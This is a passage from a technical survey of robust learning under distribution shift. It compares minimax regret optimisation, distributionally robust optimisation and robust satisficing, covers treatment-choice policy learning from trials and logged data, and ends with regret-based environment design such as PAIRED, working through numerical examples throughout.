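| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

MRO selects model 2, which gains 0.01 in the north but loses 0.5 in the south compared with model 3. DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. They suggest that such cases can occur in practice when the best models for different distributions have very different risks, possibly because of overfitting.

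MRO selects model 2 because model 1 is available. Model 1 fails completely in the south, but it sets the baseline in the north to zero. Without it, the largest regrets of models 2 and 3 would be 0.5 and 0.01, and MRO would select model 3. Savage compared this dependence on unchosen options to ordering duck because there is goose. Allowing random choices between models also removes model 2 from the solution. Using model 1 with probability 0.46 and model 3 with probability 0.54 gives an expected regret of about 0.28 in both distributions, whereas model 2 has a regret of 0.5 in both.

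A developer can also limit regret without minimising it. Agarwal and Zhang interpret invariant risk minimisation, a method for ignoring misleading features, as selecting the model with the lowest risk on the pooled data from those whose regret is below some limit in every training domain. With a limit just above 0.51 and equal amounts of data from north and south, this rule selects model 3.

### How much data MRO needs

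The main guarantee assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the prediction, that no weight exceeds B, and that the model class is not too complex. With high probability, the model that MRO selects from n cases then has a regret under every candidate of at most

the smallest achievable largest regret + a term of order B/√n.

The order term omits factors for the complexity of the model class, the logarithm of the number of candidates and the required confidence. Agarwal and Zhang use B/√n in their summary, but their full theorem is stronger because it depends mainly on the mean square of the weights. Importance weights average 1 and are at most B, so their mean square is at most B, and the error term is of order √(B/n) + B/n. With B = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for B/√n, before the omitted factors.

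DRO has a similar guarantee for the largest risk, but it says little about quiet distributions. Take several normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. MRO's bound on the risk in each is that distribution's own variance plus the error term, while DRO's bound is the largest variance in the set plus the error term. (This compares upper bounds only. With unlimited data, DRO would find the shared mean too.)

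Agarwal and Zhang prove a faster rate for squared loss and convex classes. A class is convex if, for any two models in it, it also contains every model that outputs a weighted average of their predictions. Writing R* for the smallest achievable largest regret, the bound becomes

R* + a term of order √(R* × B/n) + B/n.

In a convex class, the mean squared difference between f's predictions and the best model's is at most f's regret. A model with little regret therefore makes nearly the same error as the best model on most cases, so the difference between their losses varies little and can be estimated from a small sample. The loss itself varies from case to case even for the best model, because the outcomes are noisy.

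The error shrinks like B/n only if R* is zero or close to it, which means one model is nearly the best for every candidate. Otherwise the square-root term dominates in large samples, and the rate is 1/√n again.

Agarwal and Zhang also show that, under the same assumptions, DRO's largest risk sometimes approaches its optimum no faster than 1/√n. Their example has two distributions whose means are 1 apart. In each, the outcome is 1 above or 1 below the mean with equal probability. The best output is the midpoint between the means. Sampling error moves the estimated midpoint by about 1/√n, and any move from the true midpoint increases the distance to one of the means. The largest risk therefore rises in proportion to the error, not to its square.

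MRO does no better on this problem. The noise is the same in both distributions, so MRO's best output is the same midpoint. MRO estimates it by averaging the two sample means, with a standard error of 1/√n, and the largest regret rises in proportion to the error, just as the largest risk does. R* is 1/4 here, so this agrees with the bound. The example proves a limit for DRO, but it doesn't show a case in which MRO learns faster.

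### Scaling the regrets

The error term in MRO's guarantee depends on the largest weight across all candidates. If the list contains the training distribution, with weights of 1, and a rare group, with weights of up to 100, the guarantee for both is of order 100/n even at the faster rate, although the sample is far more informative about the training distribution. Agarwal and Zhang therefore propose a scaled version, which divides each candidate's estimated regret by its own number c before taking the largest. For squared loss and convex classes, c is the candidate's largest weight. In general, it is the root mean square of the candidate's weights plus 1/√n times their largest value.

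If one model is best under every candidate, each candidate gets its own error term, of order 1/n for the training distribution and 100/n for the rare group. In linear regression with a correct model, scaled MRO has nearly the same guarantee on the training distribution as ordinary least squares. The only difference is an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Scaling can be harmful when no model is best on every distribution, because it also changes the objective. In the earlier example of the quiet and noisy distributions, if any output from 0 to 1 is allowed and only 5% of the training cases are quiet, the largest weights are 20 for the quiet distribution and about 1.05 for the noisy one. Scaled MRO therefore allows 19 times as much regret in the quiet distribution as in the noisy one. It outputs about 0.425 instead of 0.3, which raises the regret in the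 quiet distribution from 0.04 to 0.106. Distributions that are rare in the training data get the least protection, which may be the opposite of what the developer wanted.

### The game between teacher and learner

Finding the model in step 3 is difficult because the worst candidate distribution depends on the model. Agarwal and Zhang solve the problem as a repeated game between a teacher and a learner. The teacher assigns a probability to each candidate distribution, and the learner responds with a model.

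1. The teacher starts with equal probabilities.
2. The learner averages the candidates' weights using these probabilities and runs weighted ERM once.
3. The teacher estimates the regret of the learner's model under each candidate and multiplies that candidate's probability by exp(η × regret), where η is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, the final predictor is a random choice among the learner's T models, each with the same probability.

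Step 3 is called the exponentiated gradient update. Like boosting, the procedure moves weight towards cases that the current model gets wrong, but the teacher can only use mixtures of the listed candidates. With N candidates and a step size of √(ln N / T) / B, the largest expected regret on the sample is at most 2B√(ln N / T) above the lowest value that a random choice of models can achieve.

Suppose the teacher in the two-predictor example starts with equal probabilities and uses a step size of 1. ERM first selects predictor 1, which has a regret of 0.03 in the noisy distribution and none in the quiet one. The teacher multiplies the noisy distribution's probability by e^0.03, or about 1.03, and rescales. ERM keeps selecting predictor 1 for the first 65 rounds, until the quiet distribution's probability has fallen just below 1/8. It then selects predictor 2, whose regret of 0.21 in the quiet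 distribution raises that probability again. ERM selects predictor 1 for the next seven rounds before returning to predictor 2. This eight-round cycle repeats, so the share of rounds with predictor 2 approaches one eighth.

These proportions are the equilibrium of the game. If q is the probability of the quiet distribution, the expected regret is 0.03 × (1 − q) for predictor 1 and 0.21 × q for predictor 2. Both equal 0.02625 at q = 1/8. If the learner uses predictor 2 with probability 1/8, the expected regret is also 0.02625 in each distribution. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone. The value of the game, 0.02625, is a little lower than the worst-case regret of 0.03 from always using predictor 1.

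The algorithm can require a lot of computation. In this example, with half of the training cases from each distribution, B is 2. After 1,000 rounds the general bound on the excess is still 0.105, four times the value of the game. Agarwal and Zhang recommend n² rounds to make the optimisation error as small as the statistical error, though about n rounds are enough to match the slower rate. With 10,000 training cases, n² rounds mean 100 million runs of weighted ERM. The analysis also assumes that every run finds the best model in the class or comes close to it, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. The paper has no experiments, and it leaves scalable algorithms for large datasets and long lists of candidates to future work.

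### When MRO is the same as ERM on one mixture

Agarwal and Zhang state that the MRO solution also solves weighted ERM for some fixed mixture of the candidates. This is true for convex classes with squared loss, but not for every class.

At the equilibrium weights in the two-predictor example, both predictors have a weighted risk of 0.25875, so ERM can select either one, as it could with policies 1 and 2 at equal weights. If the learner must commit to one predictor, MRO selects predictor 1. ERM also selects predictor 1 whenever the quiet distribution has a weight above 1/8, but the equilibrium mixture does not meet this condition.

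No mixture of north and south makes weighted ERM select model 2, the model that MRO selects. Model 2 has an average regret of 0.5 under every mixture, while the better of models 1 and 3 averages at most 0.28. Agarwal and Zhang's counterexample to MRO is therefore also a counterexample to this claim. Their argument assumes that the lowest regret a single model can guarantee equals the lowest that a random choice of models can guarantee. The values 0.03 and 0.02625 show that these can differ.

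With a convex class and squared loss, they are equal because averaging several models' predictions is at least as good as picking one of the models at random. When any output from 0 to 1 is allowed, ERM on an equal mixture of the quiet and noisy distributions outputs the overall mean, 0.3, which is also the MRO solution. No other output does as well on this mixture.

Convexity here refers to predictions, not parameters. The average of two neural networks' outputs is usually not the output of any single network of the same size, but a developer can run both networks and average their outputs. For policies, picking one at random at the start of each use can replace averaging, as in the earlier example with three policies.

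### Groups with known labels

Developers often know which group each training case came from. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) apply minimax regret to such data. They fit a separate model to each group to get that group's baseline, so they need no importance weights. For smooth, strongly convex losses, their algorithm reduces the bound on the squared distance to the solution by a constant factor each round.

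In linear regression, if the inputs have the same covariance in all groups, minimax regret selects the centre of the smallest ball that contains every group's best coefficient vector (an ellipsoid if the inputs are correlated or differ in scale). ERM on the pooled data selects the average of these vectors, weighted by group size. DRO moves towards the vectors of the noisy groups. It selects one group's best vector whenever the noise in that group is at least as large as the risk of that vector in every other group, as it did when it output 0.5 in the earlier example.

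Mo and colleagues show that the minimax regret solution is the least-squares fit to a mixture of the groups, as the equivalence for convex classes would suggest. Only groups on the surface of the ball have positive weight. Copying a typical group a hundred times therefore changes nothing, but one outlying group can move the centre a long way, even if it is an outlier only because its data are bad.

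They also give a guarantee for groups absent from the training data, treating the K observed groups as a random sample from a larger population. The extra error is of order (ln K / K)^(1/α), where a larger α means groups close to the worst one are rarer. In their linear regression result, α is typically about p if the coefficients vary freely in p dimensions. With five coefficients, halving this error takes 32 times as many groups, ignoring the logarithm.

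In simulations, Mo and colleagues trained each method on 100 groups of 1,000 cases and tested it on 10,000 new groups from the same population. Pooled ERM's largest regret rose when most training groups came from one narrow cluster, and DRO's rose as the groups' noise levels diverged. The minimax regret method's largest regret stayed stable and was the lowest. This is weak evidence for choosing minimax regret, because each method did nearly best on the measure it was designed to optimise.

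Their real data covered 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 US centres, and the task was to predict the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. They held out 100 patients per centre and repeated the split 30 times. On the original data, all the methods had a similar largest regret, and pooled ERM was slightly better than the rest. Minimax regret showed an advantage only after the researchers altered the outcomes at one centre. Adding random noise there made DRO much worse, and changing how patients' characteristics affected the outcomes made pooled ERM considerably worse.

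### Random forests that minimise the largest risk or regret

Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to data from several known environments. Its least computationally demanding method grows ordinary trees, then resets the values their leaves predict to minimise the largest risk across the environments. The same method can minimise the largest regret instead. Both minimisations are convex problems that standard solvers can handle.

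Freni and colleagues prove that this protection extends to every mixture of the training environments. The risk of a model on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks in the environments. The lowest achievable risk on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks in the individual environments, because the same model has to be used in all of them. A model's regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its regrets in the environments, which can't exceed the largest of them.

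One simulation used 1,000 training cases from three environments and 20 repetitions. The adapted forest reduced the largest mean squared error from 24.88 to 16.75, close to the best possible value of 16.58. The average error rose from 12.82 to 13.65, and training took about 1 second instead of 0.08. The noise had the same variance in all three environments, so in theory risk and regret have the same solution here. In a separate simulation with identical environments, and therefore no shift, the adapted forest was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

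The choice between risk and regret mattered on real data. Freni and colleagues used 1990 census data to predict house values in California's 25 largest counties. They divided the counties into five geographical groups, trained on four groups at a time and recorded the largest mean squared error among the five counties in the remaining group.

| Held-out counties | Ordinary forest | Forest minimising largest risk | Forest minimising largest regret |
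|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 |
| Group II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 |
| Group III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 |
| Group IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| Group V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

The forest trained on risk beat the ordinary forest in four groups, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. It also did better in 126 of 200 further tests with randomly chosen counties. The forest trained on regret beat the ordinary forest only in group II. The score favours the forest trained on risk because it measures the largest error, not the largest regret. The result still matters to a developer who is judged by the largest error. Neither forest had a guarantee in these tests, because a held-out county is generally not a mixture of the training counties.

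### ERM, DRO and robust satisficing

Regret can also be used to compare methods that don't minimise it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of ERM, DRO and a newer method, robust satisficing, on a given test distribution. Its version of DRO protects against all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of the training sample.

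Robust satisficing starts from an acceptable loss, which the developer sets at the lowest average loss on the training sample plus a tolerance ε. It then looks for the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

expected loss under P ≤ acceptable loss + k × (distance from P to the training sample).

The number k, called fragility, limits how fast the loss can grow as conditions move away from the training data. The ambiguity set has no boundary, but the permitted loss rises with that distance.

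Let D be the distance between the training and test distributions, and L the Lipschitz constant of the loss. All three bounds contain the difference between the lowest achievable training and test losses, and a sampling error of order 1/√n. Their remaining terms are as follows.

| Method | Part due to the shift | Price of protection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × D | none |
| DRO | L × (D − r), or 0 if r is at least D | largest rise in the loss of the best training decision within distance r |
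| Robust satisficing | k × D | ε |

The fragility k is never larger than L, so both robust methods can reduce the part due to the shift, but each has a drawback that ERM doesn't have.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the loss |1 − xz|, where the decision x lies between 0 and 1 and z is always 1 in training. ERM and DRO with a radius below 1 both select x = 1, which has no training loss, while robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 selects x = 0.4. If z changes to 4, the regret is 3 for ERM and DRO but 0.6 for robust satisficing. If z stays at 1, robust satisficing still has a regret of 0.6 and the others have none. DRO's bound in this example is the larger of D and r, so it is never better than ERM's.

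Which robust method has the better bound depends on what the developer knows about the shift. If the size is known but not the direction, setting r = D removes the shift term from DRO's bound, while the robust satisficing bound keeps a term k × D. Both methods then give up the same amount for protection, up to sampling error, so DRO has the advantage. If the direction is known and the developer underestimates the size, robust satisficing has the better bound, up to sampling error, when the assumed distance is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true one (60% for k/L = 0.4). When the assumed size is correct or too large, the bounds don't show which method is better. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

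Li and colleagues simulated a seller who ordered two products before knowing the demand. In training, demand for each product had a mean of 50 units and a standard deviation of 2, and the mean was different in the test distribution. A leftover unit cost 1, a missing unit cost 3 or 5 depending on the product, and the seller could order at most 105 units in total. The results agreed with the theoretical comparison, and DRO did worse the more the assumed shift exceeded the real one. In a second application, a network of locations ordered stock in advance and could transfer goods or place emergency orders later. When advance orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, robust satisficing had lower total costs than DRO. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and DRO had lower costs when the planner overestimated the rise.

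## Decision policies learned from experimental and logged data

A job agency may want to learn from its records whom to send on a training course. The records show what each person earned after taking or not taking the course, but never what the same person would have earned otherwise. The agency therefore can't compute the loss of every candidate policy on every record, as a developer training a classifier can for every candidate model and example. It usually has no simulator for trying out the alternative either, so it has to estimate each policy's return from a fixed set of records. Much of the theory comes from economics and medicine, where researchers call the actions treatments and a policy's average outcome its welfare.

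### Empirical welfare maximisation

The simplest case is a randomised trial, because the researchers know the probability with which each person received the treatment. To estimate a policy's welfare, they take the participants whose treatment matches the one the policy would assign, and divide each outcome by the probability of the treatment that the person received. They add up the results and divide by the total number of participants, n. If a quarter of the participants receive the treatment at random, a treated person's outcome counts four times, because that person also stands in for three similar people who were not treated.

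Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, study a method they call empirical welfare maximisation (EWM), which chooses the policy with the highest estimated welfare from an allowed class. EWM is ERM with the negatives of the weighted outcomes as losses. The class can reflect legal or practical limits. For instance, it may contain only rules that treat everyone whose weighted sum of age and income exceeds some threshold.

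Suppose the outcomes lie in a range of width M and everyone has a probability of at least κ of receiving each treatment. Let v be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of people whom its rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way (three for the rules based on age and income). Averaged over samples, EWM's regret in the sampled population is then at most

a constant × (M/κ) × √(v/n).

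The main step of the proof shows that if no policy's estimated welfare is wrong by more than e, the policy that EWM selects is within 2e of the best one, because at worst its own estimate is e too high and the best policy's is e too low. Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that for any method there is some population in which its regret is at least about 0.03 × M√(v/n), once n is at least 16v, so no method can improve on the root-n rate in every population. At this rate, halving the guaranteed regret requires four times as many participants.

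In finite samples, adding the same constant to every outcome can change the policy that EWM selects, even though it changes no treatment effect. In a trial with equal treatment probabilities, a policy that agrees with the actual treatment of 52% of participants gains 1.04 units of estimated welfare per unit added, while one that agrees with 48% gains only 0.96. Kitagawa and Tetenov propose subtracting the average outcome from every outcome before estimating welfare.

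The guarantee applies only if the target and sampled populations are the same. Suppose the mix of people changes but the treatment still has the same average effect on people with the same characteristics. If the class contains the rule that treats exactly those who benefit, that rule is best for every mix and EWM needs no correction, but EWM may need one if the class is restricted. For example, if a treatment raises women's outcomes by 2 and lowers men's by 2, and the policymaker must treat everyone or no one, treating everyone is right when 60% of the population are women and wrong when 40% are. For such cases, Kitagawa and Tetenov multiply each person's term by an importance weight, which restores the root-n rate for the new mix if the weights are known and bounded.

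### What treatment-choice theory means by minimax regret

Economists who study treatment rules also use minimax regret. In the line of work that Charles Manski began in 2004, they take the worst case over states of nature, which are possible distributions of outcomes in the population under study. They average a method's regret over the samples that each state could produce, and look for the method whose largest average is smallest. Robust learning instead takes the worst case over target populations that differ from the one that produced the sample.

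Opocher points out that the usual treatment-choice version assumes that the sampled and target populations are the same and that the researcher commits to a method before learning anything about the state beyond the limits set in advance. The guarantee applies to the method, so a policymaker can't use it to judge how good the recommendation from one particular sample is.

Suppose researchers give each of two treatments to 300 patients and recommend the one with more successes, tossing a coin if there is a tie. This rule minimises the maximum regret, which is 0.0069. Regret is largest when both success rates are close to 50% and differ by about 3 percentage points. The rule then recommends the worse treatment in about 23% of samples, so its regret is about 0.23 × 0.03, or 0.007. A larger difference would increase the regret from a wrong recommendation but would be easier to detect. However,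 if the treatment that is 3 points better in the trial population is 10 points worse at a new hospital, recommending it there has a regret of 0.10, and a larger trial would make that recommendation more likely.

Maximin often can't distinguish between treatment rules in such problems, as Guggenberger and Huang (2025) point out in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*. If the possible states include one in which no treatment ever works, every rule has a lowest expected outcome of zero.

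Exact minimax-regret rules are known for only a few problems, so Guggenberger and Huang approximate them using fictitious play, a game in which the policymaker and nature take turns choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past moves. With 300 patients per treatment, there are about 10^13,636 rules to consider, even after symmetry excludes many others. The policymaker can find the best reply without listing them by using Bayes' rule to choose, for each possible trial result, the treatment with the higher expected success rate against nature's past moves. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the resulting rule's largest regret matched the known minimum to five decimal places.

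Opocher describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye in which minimax regret also makes the data useless. It concerns characteristics measured on a continuous scale, such as exact income. No two people in the sample have the same value, and if the effect may vary without limit from one value to the next, one person's outcome gives no information about anyone else. A policymaker who follows minimax regret then tosses a coin for each person, whatever the data. EWM avoids this problem because it measures regret against the best rule in a class of limited complexity.

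Some models account for both sampling error and a difference between populations. In one by Stoye, which Opocher also covers, the effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the sampled population by up to b. If σ is the standard error of the estimated effect, the minimax-regret rule follows the sign of the estimate when b is at most about 1.25σ and randomises when b is larger. With σ = 0.04, roughly the value in the trial with 300 patients per treatment, the rule still follows the sign of the estimate if b is 5 percentage points. If b is 10 points and the estimated gain is 5 points, it recommends the treatment with about 77% probability.

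*Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021), by Ishihara and Kitagawa, is about a policymaker who has no data from the target population, only estimates from studies elsewhere. The policymaker adopts the treatment if a weighted average of the estimates is positive. To minimise maximum regret, the weights must balance sampling error against the largest bias that differences between the populations could cause. According to Opocher, these weights put more emphasis on the bias than those that minimise mean squared error do.

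### How candidate policies create their own shift

Many websites log decisions from a simple kind of problem called a contextual bandit. The system observes a context, such as a visitor's age, picks one of several actions and receives a reward for that action alone. Offline learning uses the log of one policy to choose another. Each candidate policy selects actions with different frequencies from the logging policy, so the distribution of actions shifts even if the visitors stay the same.

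A common approach is to fit a reward model, which predicts the reward from the context and the action, and then choose the policy with the highest predicted reward. As Agarwal and Zhang explain, the model should be accurate for the actions that the candidate policy would choose. The ideal regression for a candidate π therefore weights each logged case by

π(action | context) / μ(action | context),

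where μ is the logging policy. These weights are different for every candidate, so developers usually simplify or skip them.

Suppose half the visitors are young and half are old. Offer A earns 0.6 from everyone, while offer B earns 0.8 from the young and 0.2 from the old. The logging policy showed B to 90% of the young and 10% of the old. The reward model predicts one number per offer, regardless of age. Fitted to the raw log, it predicts 0.6 for A and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for B, so the developer shows B to everyone and earns 0.5. For offer B, the regression correctly predicts 0.5 with the weights for the policy that always shows B, and 0.8 with the weights for the policy that shows B only to the young, so no single prediction is correct for both policies.

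Agarwal and Zhang suggest using MRO to fit the reward model, with the weights of all the candidate policies as the set of possible shifts and regret measured in squared prediction error. If the candidates are the four policies that assign one offer to each age group, the selected model predicts 0.5 for B. The developer now shows A to everyone and earns 0.6, up from 0.5, but showing B only to the young would earn 0.7. A reward model that ignores age can't predict this, so low regret for the model doesn't ensure low regret for the policy chosen with it.

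Agarwal and Zhang describe this application but don't test it. If the logging policy never took an action in some context, that action has infinite weight there, and MRO's guarantee doesn't apply. Fitting the baseline regressions for all the candidates also takes a lot of computation if the policy class is large.

### Maximising the worst-case advantage

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, applies the worst case directly to the policy. Let τ(x) be the average effect of the treatment on people with characteristics x, and let π(x) be 1 if the policy treats them and 0 if not. The policy's advantage is the average of

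(2π(x) − 1) × τ(x).

In the formula for a policy's advantage, a treated person contributes the treatment effect and an untreated person contributes minus the effect. Mandal introduces the advantage as the gain over treating no one, but the formula gives twice the gain over treating a randomly chosen half of the population. Both gains rank policies the same way in any single population, but may rank them differently by their worst case across populations.

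The objective is to maximise the lowest advantage over an f-divergence ball, which contains every distribution of characteristics whose f-divergence from the training distribution is within a chosen limit. An f-divergence is the average, over the training distribution, of a convex function f of the importance weight w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses w log w, and the χ² divergence uses (w − 1)²/2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at 1/α instead of limiting an average. The worst-case advantage is then the average advantage among the fraction α of people for whom the policy does worst.

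The treatment effects τ(x) are the same for every distribution in the ball. The rule that treats exactly those who benefit maximises every person's contribution, so it has the highest advantage under any reweighting. If the class contains this rule, the robust method and EWM have the same target, and their results can differ only because the sample is finite. If the class excludes it, their targets can differ too.

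The estimator works as follows:

1. Split the records into three parts.
2. Use one part to fit a model m(x, W) of the outcome with treatment (W = 1) and without it (W = 0), and another to fit a model e(x) of the probability of treatment. Fit both to minimise their worst-case error over the ball.
3. For each person in the third part, with outcome Y, compute the score m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + (W − e(x)) / [e(x)(1 − e(x))] × (Y − m(x, W)).
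4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case weighted average of (2π(x) − 1) × score.

The score is the predicted effect plus a correction for the prediction error. For example, the models might predict an outcome of 0.6 with treatment, an outcome of 0.5 without it, and a treatment probability of 0.25 for a treated person whose actual outcome is 1. The predicted effect is then 0.1, the correction is (1 − 0.6)/0.25 = 1.6, and the score is 1.7. A single score can be far from the true effect, but researchers call these scores doubly robust because their average over many similar people is right if either the outcome model or the treatment-probability model is right.

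If the errors of the two models shrink like n^(−β) and n^(−γ), and the policy has d adjustable parameters, the worst-case advantage of the selected policy falls short of the best achievable one by an amount of order

n^(−(β+γ)) + √(d log n / n).

Two models whose errors shrink like n^(−1/4) are therefore enough for the root-n rate, apart from the logarithm. Mandal calls this shortfall "regret", but it is a difference between two worst cases that may occur in different populations, so bounding it doesn't bound the policy's regret in any particular population.

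A second algorithm has a faster rate, between 1/√n and 1/n, if few people have effects close to zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov had proved the same rate for EWM without shift. Mandal proves it for Kullback–Leibler balls of any size and for small χ² balls, but does not settle the CVaR case. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the rule that treats exactly those who benefit. EWM has the same target in that case, so the theorem is a weaker argument for the robust objective.

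Mandal tested the first approach on simulated data modelled on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The training data came from three counties with 400 people each, and the test data from three others with 1,500 each. The policies were small decision trees fitted by a form of fictitious play. People with more education benefited more from job training in the training counties but less in the test counties. Over 12 seeds, the CVaR version with α = 0.3 did significantly better than ERM in the training counties and in test counties such as Alameda and Butte.

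The theory doesn't explain this success, because the ball covers changes in who is in the population, whereas the experiment reversed the relation between education and the effect, which no reweighting can reproduce. ERM's poor result in the training counties suggests that small samples or the approximate search for trees hurt its performance, and the robust version may have been more stable. Mandal also notes that the analyst has to choose the size of the ball, which trades average performance for protection, and suggests calibrating it with a small sample from the target population.

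When outcomes shift but the people stay the same, planning for the worst case may not change which policy is chosen. Opocher reports a result by Adjaho and Christensen that if outcomes have no lower limit and can shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, every policy's worst-case welfare is its original welfare minus ε, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Kido limits the shift separately for each combination of characteristics, and the ranking can then change. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) links outcome shifts of this kind to policies that may decline to decide.

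### Welfare, advantage and regret

In records from ordinary practice, the people who chose the treatments may also have known things that the records omit. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that this hidden information changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. If the recorded characteristics imply a 50% chance of treatment and Λ is 2, the true chance lies between one third and two thirds. Many distributions of outcomes are then compatible with the same data, even without any shift. Jin and colleagues maximise either the worst-case welfare over these distributions or the worst-case improvement in welfare.

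Their robust method and EWM gave very different recommendations on real data. For a US job-training programme, EWM recommended training nearly everyone, while the robust method became more selective as Λ rose and favoured people with more education and lower previous earnings. For the preschool programme Head Start, EWM recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from poorer families with less educated mothers. The true effects are unknown, so these applications can't show which recommendations were better.

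In a single known population, maximising welfare, maximising advantage over a baseline and minimising regret all lead to the same policy, but the three criteria can lead to three different policies when each is applied to the worst case over several possible populations. Suppose a policymaker has to choose a rule for allocating job training in a county that may be poor or rich. The table gives average earnings in thousands of dollars.

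| | Poor county | Rich county | Lowest welfare | Lowest advantage over training no one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train no one | 12 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Narrow rule | 13 | 21 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Broad rule | 15 | 19 | 15 | −1 | 2 |
| Train everyone | 16 | 18 | 16 | −2 | 3 |

Worst-case welfare favours training everyone. Earnings are lower in the poor county under every rule, so the losses in the rich county don't affect this choice. Worst-case advantage favours the narrow rule, the only one that raises earnings in both counties. Minimax regret favours the broad rule, which is never more than 2 below the best available result.

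A policymaker who must not leave any county worse off than under current practice has a good reason to use the worst-case advantage, but the choice of rule then depends on the baseline. Training a randomly chosen half of the population, the baseline in Mandal's formula, earns 14 in the poor county and 19 in the rich one. Against this baseline, the worst-case advantages of the four rules, in the order of the table, are −2, −1, 0 and −1, so the broad rule is now best by this criterion.

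As in the earlier example with three policies, randomising can lower the largest regret. Tossing a coin between the narrow rule and training everyone gives an expected regret of 1.5 in both counties, compared with a largest regret of 2 for the broad rule. Its lowest expected advantage over training a random half is 0.5, compared with 0 for the broad rule. Randomising can't raise the lowest welfare above 16, because no rule earns more than that in the poor county. When the baseline is training no one, randomising can't raise the lowest advantage above 1, because no rule gains more than that in the rich county.

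## Teachers that generate training environments

The job agency had to work from old records, but a developer with a simulator can try any policy in any situation the simulator can produce. The developer must then choose which situations to train the policy on. Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design (UED) to automate this choice.

UED starts from an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A teacher sets the parameters to create a level, and a learner trains on it. The teacher then sets the parameters again in response to the learner's new policy. Parameters can also change during an attempt, as when a simulated robot gets a different push at every time step. The developer specifies which settings are possible, but not how often each occurs.

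Formally, a teacher is a rule that assigns a distribution over parameter settings to every policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that nearly any sensible ranking of policies matches the order of their average returns under some teacher, so choosing a teacher amounts to choosing a decision rule. The ranking only has to put one policy above another whenever its worst return beats the other's best, and to treat policies that always earn the same fixed return as equal.

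### Unsolvable levels

Domain randomisation, the counterpart of the principle of insufficient reason, is the simplest teacher because it does not depend on the learner's policy. A return-minimising teacher searches for the levels where the learner's return is lowest, and the learner's best response is the maximin policy. If the teacher maximises the learner's regret instead, the best response is the minimax regret policy.

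The return-minimising teacher is the only one of the three that gains from levels nobody can solve. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, a learner that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the learner currently fails in all three of these mazes:

| Maze | Learner's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
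|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 25 steps away | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Goal 200 steps away | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three mazes are equally good for a return-minimising teacher at first. Once the learner starts to solve the other two, only the walled-off maze keeps the learner's return at 0, so the teacher builds walls around the goal. The learner can't improve there, because every policy earns the same return. Domain randomisation produces some unsolvable mazes by chance, but it doesn't tend to produce more of them.

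The regret-maximising teacher gets no reward from the walled-off maze and the most from the maze with the nearest goal. Harder mazes give it more reward than easier ones only after the learner has mastered the easier ones, so training becomes a curriculum. This order depends on the time penalty, since both solvable mazes would have a regret of 1 if every success earned 1.

### PAIRED

A regret-maximising teacher needs to know the best achievable return in each new level, which is rarely available. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their algorithm is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Each round has these steps:

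1. The teacher builds a level. In the maze experiments, it chose a starting point, then a goal, and then up to 50 blocks, one at a time, on a grid of 13 by 13 cells.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The teacher and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

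The two agents can also train on their ordinary returns, while only the teacher trains on regret. This worked better for solving long mazes, possibly because an agent's regret also depends on the other agent's luck.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy under two conditions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing strategy alone. The teacher and the antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing their strategies together. The teacher and the antagonist then act as a single player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss. In such a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy minimises the largest expected loss, and the loss here is regret.

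The teacher and the antagonist have to coordinate. Suppose, for example, that no maze has ever contained a locked door, and neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can open one. The teacher gains nothing by adding a door, since both agents would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors that never appear. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist fails in every maze with a door. Dennis and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, but this still allows both to fail. Their experiments also suggest that coordination matters, since transfer results got worse when they replaced the fixed antagonist with whichever agent was currently doing best.

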